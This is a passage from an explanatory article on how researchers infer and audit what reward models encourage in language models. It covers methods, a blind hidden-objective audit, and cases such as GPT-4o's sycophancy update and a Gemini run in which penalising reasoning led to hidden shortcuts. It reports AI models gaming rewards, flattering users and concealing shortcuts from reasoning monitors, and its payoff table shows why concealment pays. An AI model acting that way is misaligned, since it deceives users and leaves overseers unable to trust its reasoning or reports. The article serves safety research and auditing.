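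The panel in the fourth step is a fairly weak check. In most of the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings, and the panel consisted of the same model and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The program accepts an objective if the ratings differ from the panel's average by no more than 0.15. Since GPT-4o-mini's ratings are also half of that average, the two models can disagree by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the objective will still pass. When 15 people rated responses using the same descriptions, their ratings correlated at about 0.5 with the model's.

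### What "over 90 percent" measures

Chen and colleagues first tested Obj-Disco on rewards they had written themselves. For summaries, the reward was an equal mix of thoroughness, clarity and family-friendliness. In one example where they asked for five objectives instead of three, the first three closely matched the hidden ones and the other two were narrower variants.

The main measure is the true reward earned by a new model trained on the discovered objectives, divided by the true reward earned by the original trained model. Obj-Disco was the only method to exceed 90 percent consistently, both with the written rewards and with popular open-source reward models. Asking a language model for the whole list of objectives at once sometimes came close, but the results varied more.

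This is the basis for the claim that Obj-Disco captures over 90 percent of reward behaviour, but the ratio does not subtract the reward the model received before training. If a model starts at 0.80 and ordinary training raises it to 0.85, a list that changed nothing would still score 94 percent. The ratio also depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. If the two models being compared score 4 and 5, the ratio is 80 percent, but adding 10 to both scores raises it to 93 percent. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how much of a reward a list explains.

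Two human studies gave positive but modest results. In one, 20 participants saw sets of responses from successive checkpoints and chose which of four objectives the responses illustrated. They were right 39.9 percent of the time when Obj-Disco picked the examples and 25.5 percent when the examples were random, about the rate expected from guessing. In the other, 16 participants saw a response from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four alternatives. They picked the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6 percent of the time, the one from the model trained on the all-at-once list 27.1 percent, and the one from the untrained model 20.6 percent.

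### The safety case study

The reward model with the 0.08 weight on permissiveness comes from a test of whether Obj-Disco can find an incentive developers would not want. Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to score well on helpfulness, using conversations in which many users ask for something harmful. They ran each method 34 times and had a language model flag any clearly misaligned objectives in the lists produced.

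| Method | Runs that found a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 20 of 34 |
| Choosing from 15 objectives prepared in advance | 15 of 34 |
| Obj-Disco with random prompts instead of badly predicted ones | 11 of 34 |
| Choosing from 3 objectives prepared in advance | 8 of 34 |
| Filtering proposals without choosing the best fit | 7 of 34 |
| Asking for the whole list at once | 0 of 34 |

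The lead over the 15 prepared objectives could easily be due to chance ($p=0.33$). According to the lay summary of *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, the method "consistently caught" the behaviour, but individual runs missed it 14 times in 34. Running the program several times would help. If runs are independent, three of them have a 93 percent chance of finding a misaligned objective at least once.

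Different runs can also produce descriptions that seem to conflict. One run listed permissiveness about illegal acts as something the reward encouraged, while another listed less endorsement of illegal activities, with a weight of 0.03. Both can be true, since a model can discuss a crime without endorsing it, but a developer who saw only the second description would have been reassured. It seems best to treat each item as a hypothesis to check against actual responses, as the researchers did here.

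### Predicting a score and finding its cause

An objective can predict a reward model's scores even when the reward model doesn't respond to it. Suppose a reward model scores answers only on length, giving 1 point per 100 words, and longer answers usually contain more facts. "Includes more facts" would then predict the scores well. If it were added to the list of objectives first, there would be little error left for "is longer" to explain, and "is longer" might never be added.

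Chen and colleagues describe their objectives as causal because models trained on them behave like the original model. This similarity is better evidence than a good fit to the scores, but the mistaken objective in the example could also pass this test, because training a model to include more facts would make its answers longer, and the longer answers would earn a high true reward.

A more direct test changes one attribute and keeps the rest the same. Here, one could pad an answer to three times its length without adding any facts and see whether the score rises from 1 to 3. Anyone who can query the reward model can do this. But few edits change only one thing. Removing the caveats from an answer, for example, also makes it shorter and more confident.

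### Reading the preference data

Another approach skips the reward model and describes the preference pairs used to train it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. They reverse it, looking for the constitution $c$ of at most $n$ principles that best reproduces a set of existing judgements:

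$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\left(p_o,\,p_M(c)\right)\quad\text{such that } |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ are the original choices and $p_M(c)$ are the choices language model $M$ makes when it follows the constitution $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

Their program shows a language model one pair at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has a language model apply each one to the pairs. It then ranks the principles by the number of choices they correctly predict minus the number they incorrectly predict, and keeps the best.

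In a first test, the researchers made 30 pairs from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The program often produced principles close to those rules, and following them improved agreement with the labels.

They also used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs judged by people. With the original labels, a language model agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one, so high agreement was not evidence that the principles mattered. The researchers then reversed every label to test this. On 65 unseen pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27 percent of the time by default and 66 percent of the time with a constitution derived from 65 other pairs. The constitution clearly contained information about the labels, although GPT-4o still disagreed with about a third of them.

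GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. The result therefore depends on the model that reads the principles as well as on their content. A person might also interpret them differently.

By default, the program discards principles that apply to less than 10 percent of the pairs, because they may not generalise. This can hide rare problems. For example, if only 5 percent of the pairs involve illegal acts, even a strong preference about them would not appear in the constitution.

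*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also starts from preference pairs but uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents each text by the few that are active in it. The method finds features that predict which response people chose and describes them in plain language. One such feature, from the related *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, is the use of several paragraphs and headers. That paper reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six widely used datasets.

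Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. For example, if the two responses in each pair are equally polite, the labels can't show whether raters care about politeness. They also found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When they relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37 percent with no loss of general performance. Because changing the labels changed the behaviour, this is evidence of causation and not only correlation.

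A description of the data may not match what the reward model learned. The model may miss a preference that the raters clearly expressed, or learn something that merely accompanied it. Checking for this requires looking at the model's own scores.

### Inferring a reward from a model's outputs

Outside auditors may not have the reward model or the preference data, but they can often collect responses from a language model before and after training and ask what reward would explain the difference.

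In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small language models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to be less toxic. The reward for that training came from a toxicity classifier, so they knew what reward the method should recover. Their method takes pairs of toxic and non-toxic text and returns a scoring function, which is a linear layer on top of the language model's internal representation. The loss falls by 1 for each point by which the non-toxic text outscores the toxic text, and rises by 2 for each point by which it scores lower.

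The paper summarises its result as up to 85 percent accuracy in predicting human preferences. In the detailed results, the scoring function correctly classified single sentences as toxic or non-toxic 84 percent of the time for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one. Half of the test sentences were toxic, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the main experiment, the training examples also seem to have been labelled sentences from a toxicity dataset, used in place of the model's outputs. A scoring function trained on such sentences would learn to recognise toxicity whatever the language model's real objective was. The paper's scoring function classified sentences slightly better than the original classifier, which suggests that it learned the labels instead of reproducing the classifier's mistakes.

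Some of the other checks are more informative. Adding toxic words to a harmless sentence made its score negative, and removing them from a toxic sentence raised its score. Training the 70-million-parameter model on the inferred reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the original reward. For the larger model, the original reward lowered that probability only from 23.7 to 22.2 percent, so matching that result proves little.

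Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight scoring functions that classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores, as expected from the general limits on inferring rewards from behaviour. Bou and colleagues address this ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. For each prompt, their Alignment Auditor takes one response from before training and one from after, and treats the second as preferred under the Bradley-Terry model. The reward is again a weighted sum of the language model's internal features. The program splits the pairs into five batches and uses the distribution inferred from each batch as the starting point for the next.

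The distribution became much narrower over the five rounds, but a narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same result whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches. Bou and colleagues report a far narrower distribution from five batches than from a single round, so either the single round used less data or the extra certainty comes from their approximation.

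Retraining gave better evidence. A model trained on the average reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken text. Models trained on rewards from the later rounds wrote fluent responses and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the true reward. On a second task, helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the trained model's response in about 73 percent of pairs.

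*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a plain-language description, which neither of these methods returns. It first trains a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model. To do this well, the network has to learn the ratio of each response's probability after training to its probability before. If the trained model is the optimal policy under a KL penalty, that ratio reveals the reward, just as it does for DPO's implicit reward. A response that became five times as likely has a reward $\beta\log 5$, or about $1.6\beta$, higher than one whose probability stayed the same. GRPO's updates lead to a different relationship between reward and probability, so the same calculation would give a distorted reward for a model trained with GRPO.

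IR³ then uses a sparse autoencoder to split the score into features, and GPT-4o summarises the text that activates each one. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. To find features linked to it, IR³ needs 100 to 500 examples of reward hacking and selects the features that contribute unusually strongly to their scores. For a reward model biased towards length, the features fell into four groups: verbosity, restatement, caveats and padding.

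Beigi and colleagues checked the reconstructed scores against five known reward models and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. They also trained models on the reconstructed rewards, and GPT-4 preferred these models' responses to those of the original trained models 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The descriptions are harder to assess. It is not very surprising to find verbosity in examples chosen because they are too long, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing examples makes the method less useful for problems nobody anticipated. OpenAI's audit of its chatbot's goblin habit also began with a behaviour that people had already noticed.

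### Searching for a hidden objective

A blind test can show whether investigators would find an objective they haven't been told about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things users would not want. They then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, using methods such as sparse autoencoders, carefully chosen prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its responses, did not find it.

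With only four teams, the effect of access is hard to separate from skill or luck, but the result is still a reason to doubt that responses alone will usually be enough. The Alignment Auditor and IR³ can compare the trained model with an earlier version, which the fourth team could not do. Their tests were also easier because the researchers knew which reward they were trying to recover.

Chen and colleagues point out that looking for one planted objective differs from describing everything a reward encourages. A real reward model may have many small biases rather than one hidden objective. The blind test is probably better for judging whether auditors can find a serious problem, while the tests with written rewards are probably better for judging whether a list of what the reward encourages is complete.

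### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds that a reward favours long answers will probably want to subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward model's score, with four runs per setting.

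| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy did not change during training, so the penalty caused both effects. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes up space, and that reward models already score confident-sounding answers higher. The experiment does not isolate this mechanism, and the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy.

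A penalty on length can favour confidence. In an invented example, a reward model gives 10 points to a 200-token answer that explains the uncertainty and 8 points to a 100-token answer that leaves it out. After a deduction of 4 points per 100 tokens, the first answer is worth 2 and the second 4, so training now favours the overconfident answer. But suppose the reference model almost never writes the overconfident answer, and often writes a 100-token answer that mentions the uncertainty briefly and scores 7, or 3 after the deduction. Then the same penalty produces the short, honest answer the developer wanted.

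A benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers would give identical results in both cases, because the reward and the answers are the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the measurement includes the true reward of every response. To tell the two apart, developers have to train or select responses with the corrected reward and see what else changed. The researchers recommend doing this with at least two reference models and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to rule out such a shift.

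Chen and colleagues made one repair of this kind. When Obj-Disco listed giving more detail about illegal activities as an objective, they replaced it with one that discouraged harmful advice, retrained the model and ran the program ten more times. None of the new lists contained a misaligned objective. If the program had still been finding one in 59 percent of runs, the chance of ten runs in a row without one would have been about 1 in 7,000. This check does use responses from the retrained model, but the judge flagged only clearly harmful objectives, so the check could have missed a milder side effect.

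## Cases in which an objective's content surprised its authors

Researchers have mostly tested automated discovery of objectives on rewards whose content they already knew. Objectives in real use have surprised the people who chose them. One well-documented case comes from American health care, and three come from AI companies.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as additional nursing and appointments, to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to find these patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one that affects millions of people in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed help, but the algorithm gave each patient a risk score by predicting how much their care would cost.

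Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Only 3 percent of patients reached the score that qualified them for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The gap arose because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The difference was about $1,800 a year for patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

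Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $10,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $8,200. A perfect predictor of cost scores the first patient higher, even though both need the same help.

To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until both groups were equally sick at the threshold. The share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

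The researchers reduced the bias by changing what the algorithm predicts. In models they trained themselves, predicting the number of active chronic illnesses instead of cost raised the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. They also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

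The developers could have foreseen this problem. They knew that the algorithm predicted cost, and research had long shown that Black Americans get less care. But the usual checks would not have revealed it, because the algorithm did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Finding the bias required comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had both the scores and the patients' medical records, which outside researchers seldom get.

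### Rewarding what users liked

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with several rewards, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It wanted to make better use of this feedback, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

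An updated OpenAI model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update incorporated user feedback, more recent data and changes to how the model used memory, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

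Several harmless-looking changes can together have this effect. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.6 points more than a flattering one, and three changes each shift the difference by 0.25 points in favour of the flattering answer. The balanced answer still scores higher after one or two changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.15 points and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is unclear. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI gave a simpler explanation: it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

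Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI decided to launch the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

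The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, so OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative.

One could have predicted the direction of the change from the reward, since people often like being agreed with. Its size was harder to predict because it depended on the weights of the other rewards and on how easily the model could learn to flatter. OpenAI could have roughly estimated the size before training by comparing the scores of answers that differed mainly in how flattering they were.

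The user trial was a poor check on this reward. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to earn high ratings by flattery would tend to do well. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the answers by a different standard.

### Where the goblins came from

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time.

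The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. This time the company found them concentrated in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others.

The model's instructions for this personality were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. That explains some of the difference, since a model following those instructions will probably use odd metaphors. But mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was responsible.

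OpenAI researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, it gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was or how often a goblin raised the score of an individual answer. The comparison also can't show whether the reward responded to the words themselves, because answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the answer would have been a more direct test.

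The model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only when that personality was switched on. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In a hypothetical example, mentions might rise from 2 to 8 percent of answers with the instructions and from 0.05 to 0.2 percent without them.

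This suggests that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to other settings, as OpenAI concluded. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so a change that makes goblins more likely in one setting can easily make them more likely in another. Another part of the training could have raised both rates, so a second run without the Nerdy reward would have been stronger evidence.

The habit could also spread between stages of training, because developers often use answers from one stage as examples for a model to imitate in a later one. If those answers mention goblins, the later model learns to mention them too. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

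This second route made goblins part of the training objective itself. The Nerdy reward gave no credit for goblins in ordinary conversations, so their appearance there was a side effect of training. For GPT-5.5, however, the fine-tuning loss was lower when the model reproduced examples that contained goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

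The goblins would have been very hard to predict from the personality's instructions, which do not mention creatures. The audit could have found them earlier, but only if someone had thought to search for words for creatures. Automated discovery of objectives works without such a hint, though it could easily miss a habit that appears in only a small share of answers. Even a complete description of the Nerdy reward would not have shown that the habit would spread beyond it.

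### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering. Developers can read these thoughts to check whether a model solved a problem properly or took a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing what the user asked. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google's Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

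Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts, the run was small and did not lead to a production model. Google analysed the run afterwards to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's reasoning.

During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

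The model's use of the telltale terms fell by 61 percent, but the number of shortcuts it discussed openly did not fall by that much. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the features associated with them. Of the 126 shortcuts at the end, 46 would be unmentioned, up from about 11, and 80 would be openly discussed, down from 89. The model presumably used fewer of the telltale terms even when it did discuss a shortcut.

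An example shows why such a penalty encourages concealment. Suppose a solution earns 1 point if it passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 60 percent of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The grader deducts half a point for any shortcut it finds, and it checks either the solution, as intended, or the reasoning.

| Behaviour | Expected score if the grader checks the solution | Expected score if the grader checks the reasoning |
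|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut that the model mentions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut that it doesn't mention | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The honest attempt scores highest in the middle column, but in the last column the best policy is to take the shortcut and not mention it. Without any penalty, a shortcut would score 1 point whether or not the model mentioned it, so the objective would give the model no reason to hide it.

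Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run. The comparison in the passage Cheng quotes covers only these mentions, so the model might have taken more shortcuts even without the misplaced penalty.

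Anyone who knew that the penalty applied to the reasoning could have predicted the concealment. Alignment researchers had warned about this effect, and Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Noticing where the penalty applied was harder, because that depends on how the training software passes text to the grader, which a description of the reward would probably leave out.

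Google is not the only company to have made this mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several incidents at Anthropic. In one of them, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the reward code could see the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

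### Comparing the causes

These surprises had four kinds of cause:

- **A wrong target.** The objective accurately measures something the designers did not want.
- **A wrong measurement.** The designers chose a reasonable target, but the measure also rewards something else.
- **A reward in the wrong place.** The reward or penalty applies to a part of the system that the designers did not mean to train.
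- **Spread.** The system behaves in a rewarded way in settings where the reward never applied.

| Case | Main cause | Other cause | What someone could have predicted from the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Wrong target | – | The bias, with data on spending by race |
| GPT-4o update | Wrong measurement | Possibly a wrong target | More flattery, but not how much |
| Goblins | Wrong measurement | Spread | Very little without testing the reward on examples |
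| Gemini training run | Reward in the wrong place | – | The concealment, if they knew what the grader read |

One way to tell a wrong target from a wrong measurement is to imagine a perfect version of the measure. A perfect prediction of cost would still rank equally ill patients differently, so cost was the wrong target for the health-care algorithm, as the score was in the boat race. A perfect judge of nerdy style would not score goblins above equally playful alternatives, so the Nerdy reward measured that style wrongly.

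The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. If the thumbs ratings were supposed to measure the quality of an answer, they were inaccurate because people also reward flattery. If OpenAI wanted answers that users like in the moment, the ratings measured that quite well and the target was wrong. OpenAI's first statement better fits a wrong target, and its later one fits an inaccurate measure. More careful ratings would help only if the problem was measurement.

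GRPO's length bias fits none of these categories. The reward and its target were both as intended, but the bias came from how the updates weighted correct and incorrect answers.

The cause also affects how much a developer has to repair. Replacing the label removed most of the bias in the health-care algorithm. The obvious repair for the Gemini run was to stop the penalty from reaching the reasoning. Removing the Nerdy reward was not enough to get rid of the goblins, because the habit had already entered the training data for other models.

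All three AI cases rely on the companies' own explanations, and only Google reported a comparison run. A method that measured the effect of each reward during training would make such explanations easier to check. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes one, called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies how different reinforcement learning pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training setups. A method like this might have shown how much of the increase in goblins came from the Nerdy reward.

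### What published cases cannot show about frequency

These four cases prove that each kind of failure can happen, but not how often. To estimate the rate, we would need to know how many objectives developers have used and how many had surprising content that nobody found or published.

Published cases probably also misrepresent which faults are most common. Suppose 10 training objectives have an obvious fault and 100 have a subtle one. Developers publish half of the obvious cases, but they find and publish only 2 percent of the subtle ones. The public would then know of five obvious faults and two subtle ones, even though subtle faults were ten times as common.

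Goblins are unusually easy to notice and count, and a company loses little by writing about them. A reward that made answers slightly less honest would be harder to detect and more embarrassing to disclose. OpenAI had little choice but to explain the GPT-4o update because so many people had seen the results, but Google could have kept quiet about a small run that never became a product.

Some failures also make others harder to find. Redwood Research notes that when training affects a model's written reasoning, researchers may not notice that the model is gaming its training, or may see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional.

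Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. That would make it easier to tell whether a rise in published cases reflects more failures or more openness. To estimate how common the failures are, researchers would still have to audit a random sample of objectives, including ones nobody had reason to worry about.
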